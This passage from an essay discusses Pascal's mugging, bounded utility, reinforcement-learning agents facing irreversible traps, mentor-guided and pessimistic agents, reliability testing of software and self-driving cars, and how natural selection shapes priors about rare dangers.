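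Suppose a timid person values y happy years at y/(y + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. She accepts the devil's first six swaps and then stops with a 99.4% chance of a million years, which seems sensible. But she would also refuse any number of years, even a billion, if it meant lowering her chance by another 0.1%. A million years is already worth slightly more than 0.999 on her scale, and nothing is worth more than 1.

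A lower limit on value seems worse. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of a bad life become less bad as they accumulate. If a period of suffering were long enough, a person who accepted a lower limit would refuse to make it vastly shorter if this also made it slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas also point out that limits make choices depend on remote events. If good lives anywhere count towards a total with an upper limit, discovering a happy civilisation in another galaxy could change which risks are worth taking on Earth.

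Someone also has to decide where the limit goes, and a limit of 10¹⁸ wallets would still let Bostrom's mugger succeed. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of AIXI with general utility functions, explains that a limit by itself doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. The utility must also be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make very little difference to it. For example, a jar of preserved berries might get better every day, with a value that rises towards 1, but be worth nothing to someone who never opens it. Opening it tomorrow is always better than opening it today, so no policy is best.

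### Lowering the prior as the stakes rise

Pascal's first reply to the mugger suggests a different repair, which is to give larger promises lower prior probabilities. If the prior probability that N lives depend on one person's choice is never more than 1/N, the expected number of lives at stake is at most 1 before any evidence. The economist Robin Hanson offered an independent reason for such a penalty. If one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so anyone should think it unlikely that they are in it.

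The penalty makes N irrelevant, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Evidence that favours the mugger's story by a million to one raises the expected number of lives to about a million, whether the mugger spoke of a trillion people or of 3^^^^3. The answer is at least definite, and it responds to evidence.

But the agent may now go on disbelieving a hypothesis despite very strong evidence. Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a shabby stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, for five dollars. A person who gave his claim a prior of one in a googolplex should apparently still disbelieve it after the stranger produces a miracle in the sky. A human lifetime is too short to gather enough evidence to overcome such a prior. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million, arriving every second for 80 years, would multiply the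 odds by about 10 to the power of 15 billion, which is negligible next to a googolplex. The prior obeys Cromwell's rule because it is not zero, but in practice the person could no more learn the truth than if it were zero.

De Blanc's theorem shows how severe the penalty must be if utility is unbounded. An agent that gives positive probability to every computable environment and still has well-defined expected utilities must violate his assumption that a program can calculate, for each hypothesis, a positive lower bound on its probability. A designer could hardly write down such a prior.

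Large stakes are also sometimes real. The dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with human extinction. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years with a billion people on it at a time, around ten quadrillion people could come to exist. That estimate rests on ordinary science rather than a stranger's word. A prior that penalised large outcomes as such would make a person doubt the estimate merely because the number is so large. Hanson's penalty would only make her doubt that her own choices could affect all those people. This is more reasonable, but it too could lead her to dismiss good evidence that they can.

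The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* nevertheless argues that extreme disbelief is the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, given the drawbacks that Beckstead and Thomas found in the alternatives. It concedes that falling credences would still permit some long-shot gambles. Extreme disbelief seems right as a description of how sensible people treat strangers who make large promises. It works less well as a general rule for priors, because it counts the size of a claim as evidence against it even when nobody has an incentive to exaggerate.

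### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The third repair leaves beliefs and values alone and treats any sufficiently small probability as zero when deciding. The earlier example of a forager with a 1% cut-off showed that such a rule can kill her if the danger is real. It also ignores small risks that add up. If every meal carries a one-in-a-million risk of death and she ignores risks of that size, three meals a day for 50 years expose her to a total risk of about 5%. She can avoid this by assessing her eating habits as a whole, but then whether she ignores a risk depends on how she groups her decisions. It also depends on how finely she divides her hypotheses. A 2% suspicion of poison falls below a 1% cut-off if she splits it into forty equal suspicions, one for each way the poison might work.

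The other weakness is that a cut-off takes effect too late. Suppose the dying person values every year equally and ignores chances below one in 1,000. She recklessly accepts the devil's first 6,904 swaps, which leave her with a chance just above that level and make it almost certain that she will die the same night. She then timidly refuses the next swap, although it is no different in kind.

The philosophy blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) recommends giving up the calculation when values become huge, since people managed without it for most of history. This is good advice for someone making a decision on the spot, but it is harder to follow for someone who has to specify an agent's behaviour in advance. As Yudkowsky emphasised, a machine that maximises expected utility won't notice that the result is absurd and stop. The designer would have to specify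 when the calculation no longer applies, and a rule for this is likely to amount to one of the repairs.

Bounded utility seems the best of the three for an artificial agent. It guarantees that expected utilities exist and doesn't require the agent to disbelieve anything. But a person who adopts it shouldn't be too uncertain about it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if someone gives any credence to a reckless theory and averages over theories by expected utility, her choices will be reckless too. If she thinks there is one chance in a million that value has no limit, the mugger only has to multiply his offer by a million.

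### Traps and the agent that tries everything

The safe response to a mugger is to do nothing and keep one's wallet. The forager's choice is harder, because avoiding the berry that may kill in a drought may leave her hungry for no reason. In reinforcement learning, a trap is a state from which an agent can't recover, and much of the field's theory assumes that there are none.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption. Its main theorem concerns strongly asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its shortfall from the best value still available shrinks to zero. This is stricter than the standard BayesExp meets, which only requires the shortfall to shrink to zero on average, but it still allows any number of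 early mistakes.

Their proof first shows that such an agent must try everything, over and over. Suppose it has infinitely many opportunities to eat the berry but eats it only five times. Now consider a computable environment that is identical to the real one until the agent eats a sixth berry, and then pays the maximum reward forever. We can call this heaven, since it mirrors the hell of the dogmatic prior theorem. The agent would see the same things in both environments, so in heaven it would also stop at five berries and never get the maximum reward. It would therefore not be asymptotically optimal in heaven, which contradicts the definition. The same argument applies to any finite number of berries and to any computable course of action.

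The second step is to bound the agent's chance of survival. If a course of action has at least probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that chance is at most about 50% after 69 attempts and less than 1% after 459. If the opportunities never run out, the agent will keep making attempts for as long as it survives, so it will be destroyed with probability 1.

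The exact theorem is that the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world an agent that can't find a way to come to harm can't do much else. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital taking away a patient's pens. The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. A slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time, including Thompson sampling and BayesExp, two of the remedies for dogmatic priors.

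Asymptotic optimality is dangerous because it must hold in every computable environment, however improbable the agent thinks it is. A dogmatic prior gives hell so much weight that the agent never explores. An asymptotically optimal agent has to act on the possibility of heaven even if it gives heaven very little weight, so it would eventually jump from a height to settle whether it could fly. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

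An ordinary Bayesian agent can leave such hypotheses unresolved. Cohen and colleagues describe one that can always get a reward of 1/2 per step, or try an alternative that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent's prior gives a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. At the start, trying once has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the time will never come. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent gives up for good. If the alternative would have started giving 1 at step 500, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given what happens to agents that explore more thoroughly.

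Surviving for a long time can also give an agent false confidence. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows falls to zero, whatever the true risk is. Suppose a forager thinks it equally likely that a plant is harmless and that it kills at one meal in 100. If it does kill at that rate, about one forager in 150 survives 500 meals, and each survivor is over 99% sure that the plant is harmless, even though her next meal still has a 1 in 100 chance of killing her. Martin and colleagues note that AIXI may still expect death from actions it has avoided, so it does not necessarily conclude that it is immortal.

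They also found that the range of rewards can matter as much as the agent's beliefs. An agent of this kind treats death as a reward of 0 forever. If it knows its environment and its other rewards lie between 0 and 1, it avoids certain death. Subtracting 1 from those other rewards puts them between −1 and 0, which makes death the best outcome available, so the agent seeks it.

### An experiment with a trapped arm

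In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much reward an agent can lose by having a bad prior about traps. Their agents repeatedly choose between two arms, like the levers of two slot machines. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which arm is better. A safe world has no traps, while in a risky world the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000.

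A Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to being in a risky world and maximises expected reward. The experiments also included a version that used Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent is Bayesian about which arm gives a reward more often, but assigns no probabilities to the world being safe or risky. It calculates the value of each choice in both kinds of world and makes the choice whose lower value is highest. Regret is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of that of someone who knows everything about the world.

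| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
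| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

We can calculate from these figures how dangerous the trap is. If each pull of the trapped arm has a chance p of bringing catastrophe, it is worth 0.7 − 1,000p on average, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. The regret for choosing the trap is therefore 1,000p − 0.4 per pull. A regret of 9.6 for a single pull gives p = 1%. The highest regrets in the risky worlds are 960, a hundred times as much, so each run lasted 100 pulls.

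If a Bayesian agent knows which arm gives a reward more often and assigns probability q to a trap there, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10q, which equals 0.3 when q is 4%. The agent pulls the arm if its credence in the trap is below 4% and avoids it if its credence is higher. An agent with a prior of 1% therefore acts differently from one with a prior of 10%, although both think that the world is probably safe.

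The misled agent learns almost nothing about the trap before a catastrophe happens. A reward of 1 is equally likely with or without the trap, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A reward of 0 has probability 0.29 with the trap and 0.30 without it, which counts slightly against the trap. After 100 typical pulls without a catastrophe, the agent's suspicion has dropped from 1% to about 0.4%. Only a catastrophe can correct the agent. In 100 pulls of an arm with a 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%, close to the 65% in the experiment. The agent here survives its catastrophe and can switch arms afterwards, but a forager would not survive to do so.

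The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this without needing a good estimate of how common risky worlds are. However, its regret is high when most worlds are safe. Its median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm in 99 of its 100 pulls, because the better arm might have been a trap. The Bayesian agent's median regret of 0.4 makes it look slightly better than it is, since a median doesn't reflect rare disasters. The 1% of worlds that are risky add about 6 to its average regret, but it still does far better than the infra-Bayesian agent.

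The infra-Bayesian agent also depends on its designer's judgement. It needs no probability for risky worlds, but the designer had to put them on its list and decide that the better arm was the one with the trap. If the list had also contained a world in which the worse arm delivered −1,000 on every pull, the agent would have taken that world into account too, however implausible it was. A hypothesis with almost no plausibility can therefore control a worst-case agent's choices even more easily than Pascal's mugger controls a Bayesian's, because the stakes needn't be extraordinary.

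In another experiment, one arm's chance of giving a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other's is between 0.4 and 0.8. Both chances may change at every step, perhaps under an opponent's control. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would continue even if the first arm gave rewards more often for a long time. This is again wise if an opponent is using the first arm as bait, but wasteful otherwise.

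### Leaving the dangerous tests to a mentor

Agents can also learn about traps from someone who already avoids them. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from a mentor, it lets the mentor choose the action and watches the result. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

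They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, some with reward dispensers and some with traps that deducted 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behaviour, but it has no such protection when it acts on its own beliefs, so it will eat a drought berry if it wrongly concludes that the berry is as good as any other.

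*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds a safeguard against this. Its agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most credible, until their combined credence exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. If that value is 0, it hands the decision to the mentor. It also randomly draws one guess about the world and one about the mentor's policy, and asks the mentor when the pair suggests that the mentor would do considerably better.

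Unlike the infra-Bayesian agent, this agent ignores the least credible hypotheses, so a hypothesis that predicts an absurd hell has no influence if its weight is small enough. The agent also does more than imitate its mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2 and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

The safety guarantee is that, for any event E that has never happened, such as eating a berry in a drought, the agent will with high probability never be the first to cause it. The proof uses a twin of the real world that is identical to it until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. This twin is another hell, and no observation before E can change the ratio between its weight and the real world's. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E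 then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The agent thus avoids untested dangers because of a hypothesis similar to the irrefutable one that kept the dogmatic forager from good food.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of success is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the real world and c is the twin's prior weight divided by w. The product c × w is therefore simply the twin's prior weight. If this is one in a million, the agent needs a β of 0.99999999 to be 99% safe. At a β of 95%, the formula guarantees nothing at all. A more complicated event usually has a twin with a smaller weight, so the agent needs to be more pessimistic to avoid it. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can help, because the real world and its twin both predict everything that happens and gain weight together.

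The guarantee thus assumes that the prior gives positive weight to the true description of the world and to the mentor's actual policy, and that it includes the twin for every event the designer would want to prevent. The method's great attraction is that the designer doesn't have to describe these events, but the range of models has to be rich enough to contain them. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, so the ideal agent needs far too much computation to build. Aryal and colleagues doubt that any practical set of models could contain the true world, since the world includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

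Pessimism also prevents new events that would be good. A forager who followed this rule in her first drought would not be the first to eat the red berry if she had another option with a worst-case value above zero. Otherwise, she would ask her mentor. The theorem doesn't require the mentor to know anything about droughts, and a mentor who had never lived through one would also have to rely on a prior.

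## What experience and natural selection can teach about rare conditions

A mentor who has never lived through a drought can still get a prior from a long record of ordinary meals, her own and other people's, or from natural selection. Some of her ancestors may have lived through droughts, and selection may have left her with a useful dislike of the berry. Some arithmetic shows how much she can learn from either source about rare conditions.

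### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose that a berry is either harmless or kills with a fixed probability q at each meal, independently of every other meal. A meal without a death has probability 1 if the berry is harmless and 1 − q if it is deadly, so after n such meals

odds that the berry is deadly = prior odds × (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in 10,000, then 10,000 meals without a death reduce the odds that the berry is deadly to 0.37 of their old value. A tribe that started with a 10% suspicion would still be about 4% suspicious. Cutting the odds twentyfold takes about 30,000 meals without a death. No one person could safely eat them all, because if the berry is deadly, 30,000 meals carry a 95% risk of death.

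Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, meaning that a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing no failures. The probability that the rate is below 3/n depends on the prior.

For very rare failures, the 3/n bound requires a very large n. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports a RAND Corporation calculation that, given this rate, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver.

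Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. One copy on a test bench would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested together would run for 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing alone can't establish reliability this high.

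They also examined two shortcuts. In the first, engineers remove bugs one by one, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard. Testing ten inputs a second, they would take about 340,000 years to find the last one.

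The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, so suppose two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system more than 300 times safer than it is. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Those programs were fairly unreliable, though, and Butler and Finelli point out that an experiment of feasible length can refute independence but can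 never confirm it for programs that hardly ever fail.

### The worst prior that fits what is known

If tests can't settle the matter, the assessor has to rely partly on a prior based on other evidence, such as a proof that the program is correct or the record of earlier products. Few assessors could honestly state a complete prior over every possible failure rate, and when the data contain few or no failures, the details they invent to complete it can determine the answer.

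Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor avoid inventing a full prior. She states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90% sure the failure rate meets a certain target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that, combined with the test results, gives the least support to the claim she wants to make.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the self-driving fleet. Suppose the makers aimed for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% sure before any road test that they succeeded. She wants to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as humans. The worst prior puts the other 10% on a fatality rate just above the human one, because of all the rates that would make her claim false, that one takes the most miles without a fatality to rule out. Her odds have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, which takes 69 million miles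 without a fatality. An assessor who is only 10% sure at the start has to go from 1:9 to 19:1 and needs 476 million.

The method guards against made-up details, but the 90% still needs a justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest this justification could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately from the car's machine learning. They also note that, on these assumptions, no number of miles would support a claim stricter than the makers' target, because the assessor has said nothing about how far the cars might surpass it.

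A worst-case prior is often not the most pessimistic one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, explain this with software that may be entirely free of faults. In the forager's terms, suppose she gives 50% to the berry being harmless and 50% to its killing at some unknown rate q. Her tribe has eaten 1,000 meals without a death, and she wants to know the chance of another 1,000. If she puts the second 50% on a berry that kills every time, the first meal without a death rules that out, and she becomes certain that the berry is safe. If she puts it on a q of almost zero, the berry is practically safe anyway. The worst case is a q of about one in 1,100, because there is then a fair chance that the first 1,000 meals cause no deaths but the next 1,000 do. In that case, the chance of another 1,000 meals without a death is still 83%. The worst-case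 chance is about 60% for a further 10,000 meals, and it approaches her initial 50% as she looks further ahead.

The same effect appears with the cars. If every fatality rate between 0 and 1 per mile is treated as equally likely, the mean rate is one death every two miles. An assessor who starts with this prior still reaches 95% confidence after about 275 million miles without a death, well before the assessor who starts with 10% confidence, because the first few miles remove nearly all the probability the prior gave to high rates.

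Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for an assessor who divides her credence among any number of ranges of failure rates and has seen any number of failures. They stress that no prior is conservative in itself, because which prior is worst depends on the claim, the data and the statistical model. A prior that is conservative about the next 1,000 meals may be too optimistic about some other question. The worst prior is the least favourable belief consistent with what the assessor has said, rather than her own belief.

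Most of these calculations assume that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from this assumption can change the result significantly. The drought berry violates the assumption completely because it is harmless in wet years.

### Natural selection as a learner

The forager's ancestors ate far more meals than she will, and their deaths affected which of them had descendants. Suppose that some members of a population inherit a dislike of the berry and others don't. From one generation to the next,

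new ratio of cautious to incautious = old ratio × (average offspring of the cautious / average offspring of the incautious)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with relative numbers of offspring in place of the likelihood ratio. An evolved prior is an expectation that this process has built into a species.

Let f be the chance that an individual needs the trait during her life, and let s be the share of her offspring that it saves when she does. On average, the trait then raises her number of offspring by about f × s. If the trait also lowers that number whether or not she needs it, as when a cautious forager passes up good food every year, selection favours it only when f × s is greater than that loss.

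Luck also affects who leaves descendants, and biologists call the resulting random change genetic drift. In a population of effective size N, roughly the number of individuals who breed, drift outweighs any advantage smaller than about 1/(2N). Price and Arkin (2016) use a similar criterion for microbes in *A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins*. They consider selection strong when N times the advantage is much greater than 1, and treat smaller differences as effectively neutral.

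Take a population of 10,000, so that the threshold is 0.005%, and a danger that one individual in 1,000 meets in her lifetime.

| Offspring the trait saves when needed | Average advantage | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | a fifth of it |
| 5% | 0.005% | equal to it |
| 100% (the danger kills before she has children) | 0.1% | 20 times it |

Genetic drift would therefore outweigh selection for a trait that gives a 1% benefit in the rare condition, but selection can favour a trait that prevents certain death in that condition, as long as it reduces fitness in ordinary life by less than 0.1%. In a population of a million, the threshold for overcoming drift is a hundred times lower, so selection could favour even the trait with the 1% benefit. Rare conditions with modest effects can thus shape the instincts of an abundant species but may not affect those of a scarce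 one.

Selection is slow even above the threshold. With an advantage of 0.1%, a trait takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99%. For humans, at 25 years a generation, that is about 230,000 years. A new mutation with this advantage that starts in a single individual has only about a 0.2% chance of becoming established, because most such mutations disappear by chance.

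### Learning from deaths

A forager can't learn anything from a meal that kills her, and as the last section showed, survivors can become wrongly convinced that a deadly plant is harmless. A lineage can still adapt to such dangers through natural selection. In the population of 10,000, about ten individuals meet the lethal danger in each generation. Those without the protective trait die childless, so the trait becomes slightly more common, even if nobody witnesses or understands the deaths. This works only if the difference between the dead and the survivors is heritable. If every forager eats the berry equally often, the poison kills some of them without making the next generation more cautious.

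A lineage can also lose a dogmatic fear that an individual would keep for life. Suppose the berry is harmless and nourishing, but nearly everyone has inherited a dread of it. Occasionally a mutation produces a forager without the dread. She eats well and may have more children, and in time her descendants may replace the fearful foragers. If the berry is instead deadly, she dies and the dread remains in the lineage. Individuals bear the risk of this exploration without having chosen it.

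This works only for hypotheses that affect the number of offspring. The soul-destroying berry would not change how many children anybody has, and neither would a perfect simulation of the world. If humans are born confident that the visible world is real, selection could have favoured that confidence because it led to useful behaviour, but not because it was true.

### Dangers that return after many generations

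A danger with a frequency of one in 1,000 may affect one individual in 1,000 in every generation, or everyone at once every thousandth generation. The average is the same, but in the second case the protective trait is useless for 999 generations in a row and may have disappeared by the time the danger comes.

Suppose that 99% of a population of 10,000 have a protective trait which costs them 0.1% of their offspring in ordinary times. If the danger kills everyone who lacks the trait, the result depends on how long it stays away:

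| Generations without the danger | Share who still have the trait | When the danger returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | few die, and the trait is universal again |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | about 45 individuals survive |
| 20,000 | almost certainly none | the population dies out |

The formula f × s is a poor guide here. If a lethal danger comes every 1,000 generations, the formula implies that the protective trait has no net advantage, since its average benefit of 0.1% equals its disadvantage. In fact, nearly everyone still has the trait each time the danger comes. If the danger comes every 20,000 generations, selection removes the trait long before it could save the whole population.

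A trait can disappear even if keeping it doesn't reduce fitness, because mutations damage genes at random and selection removes the damage only when it reduces fitness. In *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, Masel, King and Maughan model the loss of an organism's ability to adjust to changed conditions, both when keeping that ability reduces fitness and when it doesn't. In their model, rare events kill every individual that has lost the ability. The population survives if some individuals still have it when the next event arrives.

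How soon that happens depends largely on how much maintaining the ability reduces fitness. Simulations in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* found that an unneeded ability that reduces fitness would probably take hundreds of generations to disappear. But *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* reports that studies have failed to find such a reduction for the vast majority of traits, though the paper itself assumes one. If the reduction is usually tiny, abilities for rare emergencies may last much longer than the table suggests, until mutations degrade them.

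There is some evidence of this wear. Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, combined data on gene activity in thale cress, a small plant, from 306 studies and over 200 experimental treatments. Genes that were active under only a few treatments had accumulated more changes that alter proteins, both within the species and compared with a related one. We would expect this if selection removes harmful mutations less effectively from genes that plants seldom use. The pattern held after Roberts and Josephs allowed for how active and how long the genes were, although laboratory treatments are only a rough substitute for the conditions plants meet in nature. *Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection* describes similar signs of weak selection in genes that social amoebae use only when they gather into a multicellular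 body, which they don't do in most generations.

In a condition that no ancestor met, f is zero, so f × s is zero however large s is. Selection can't have prepared anyone for it, just as wet years can't test a drought hypothesis. People will respond to such a condition with whatever traits their ancestors evolved for other purposes. A fear of heights that evolved on cliffs works well on a tall building, because a fall from either is deadly. But if a new danger resembles nothing that harmed earlier generations, a person's calm about it is no evidence that it is safe.

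### Fears in place of beliefs

Even where a danger recurred often enough for selection to act on it, people may not have evolved accurate beliefs about it. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that mutation and selection can easily make people like carrots a little more, but can hardly build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Nor could an individual learn from her own experience that famine may come next year even after many generations of plenty. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that instead of an accurate prior, evolution has given people likes and dislikes that compensate for their mistaken estimates.

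In their model an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a meal that is risky to obtain, and "success" means surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent estimates the chance of success either way, but has to use the same rule for interpreting every kind of information, reliable or not. She also gets a pleasure y from the act of eating itself, on a scale where success is worth 1. She eats if

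y + estimated chance of success if she eats > estimated chance of success if she doesn't

If her estimates were perfect, the best value of y, her pleasure in eating, would be zero, since she could simply aim at success. Suppose she correctly judges her chance of success with the meal, which may be anything from 0 to 1. Her chance without the meal is really 1/3, but she has no useful information about it, and her estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without any pleasure in eating, she is undecided when the two estimates are equal. In those cases the chance with the meal averages 1/2, so she ought to eat. A pleasure of 1/3 improves her behaviour without correcting her beliefs. The cases where she is undecided are then ones where the chance with the meal averages 1/3, the same as her real chance without it.

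Samuelson and Swinkels use this idea to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp leads to a fatal bite one time in 1,000 and otherwise to nothing noticeable, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest very ill. Eating the mushroom once is then more dangerous than crossing the swamp once. But consider a forager who is 10% sure that the swamp is infested and 10% sure that the mushroom is poisonous, and who is willing to cross the swamp and eat the mushroom every day. A hundred crossings without a bite only lower her suspicion of the swamp to about 9%. If it is infested, she will eventually die there, so her overall risk of death approaches 10%. If the mushroom is poisonous, she will almost certainly survive the first meal but become so ill that she stops eating it, so her overall risk of death is only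 0.02%.

On this account, inborn fear is most valuable against dangers that kill without warning, and it should persist even when a person has been told that a particular swamp is safe. Individual experience is worst at preparing people for such dangers, so inborn fear would supply protection that experience often doesn't. But the explanation rests on invented figures and a casual observation about what people fear. It also assumes that selection can adjust feelings much more easily than beliefs, which is plausible for beliefs about vitamins but less obvious for a belief like "there are snakes here".

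### Does a biased response need a biased belief?

The psychologists Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, defend a different account, error management theory. They argue that where one kind of mistake was regularly costlier than another, selection favoured a bias towards the cheaper one. Their example is a shape in the grass that may be a snake or a stick. A forager does best to treat it as a snake when

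likelihood ratio for a snake > prior odds of a stick × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed snake)

If there are nine sticks to every snake and missing a snake is fifty times as harmful as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9/50, or 0.18. She should jump back even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce what she sees. She will usually be wrong, but she will suffer less harm overall than if she waited for better evidence. The same formula favours optimism when a missed opportunity is worse than a failed attempt, and Haselton and Nettle think it explains both kinds of bias in human judgement.

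This does not mean that the forager overestimates the number of snakes. Haselton and Nettle say someone believes a thing if she behaves or reasons as though it were true. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that this blurs the difference between biased action and biased belief. They describe a man for whom the benefit of an acceptance so outweighs the harm of a rejection that a 1% chance of acceptance is enough reason to approach a woman. He knows that 2% of women would welcome him, so he approaches all of them and is rejected 98% of the time. His behaviour looks wildly overconfident, but his belief is correct and he is maximising his expected payoff.

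If that were all, error management would be ordinary decision theory under another name. McKay and Efferson think the theory adds something new only if brains are limited in how well they can form Bayesian beliefs, so that distorting a belief is an available way to produce the right behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar assumption, but in their account feelings make the correction instead of distorted beliefs. Behaviour alone can't show which account is right, because a person could be more cautious due to a stronger belief that the danger is present, a higher estimate of the harm a mistake would do, a stronger belief that one kind of mistake is worse than the other at all, or endless combinations of the three.

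An accurate belief and an exaggerated fear can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. Suppose three barefoot foragers jump back from every doubtful shape. The first accurately puts the chance of a snake at 2% and knows how much a bite would harm her. The second puts it at 30%. The third has an inborn dread that no information can reduce. Then they all get thick boots, which make a missed snake only ten times as bad as a false alarm, so jumping back is worthwhile only when the chance of a snake is above about 9%. The first forager now walks on, while the other two keep jumping. Selection could not have favoured any of the three over the others while their ancestors went barefoot, because all three would have jumped back from the same shapes.

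## How evolved human priors perform in unusual conditions

Boots put the foragers in conditions that natural selection had never acted on. Spaceflight and aviation do the same to real people, and laboratories can do it at lower cost, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how old expectations work in new conditions. It is often hard to tell whether those expectations evolved. An adult who has lived with gravity and sunlight for decades could have learned what to expect of them, and she might behave much the same if she had inherited those expectations.

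### Catching a ball in orbit

Anyone who wants to catch a dropped ball has to allow for its speeding up as it falls, but people are poor at seeing acceleration. Jörges and López-Moliner (2017) argue in *Gravity as a Strong Prior* that people rely instead on a very confident expectation that falling things accelerate at the Earth's rate, 1g.

Joseph McIntyre and his colleagues studied how astronauts caught a ball in weightlessness on a space shuttle flight. The ball moved down towards the astronaut's hand at a constant speed of 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second, but the astronauts began to move too early, as if it were going to accelerate. On the third day of the flight, they turned their forearms too soon, partly reversed the movement and then caught the ball. On the ninth and fifteenth days, their movements were smoother but still started too early. The sample was small because the shuttle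 carried only seven people, and as of 2017 this was the only study of catching in space.

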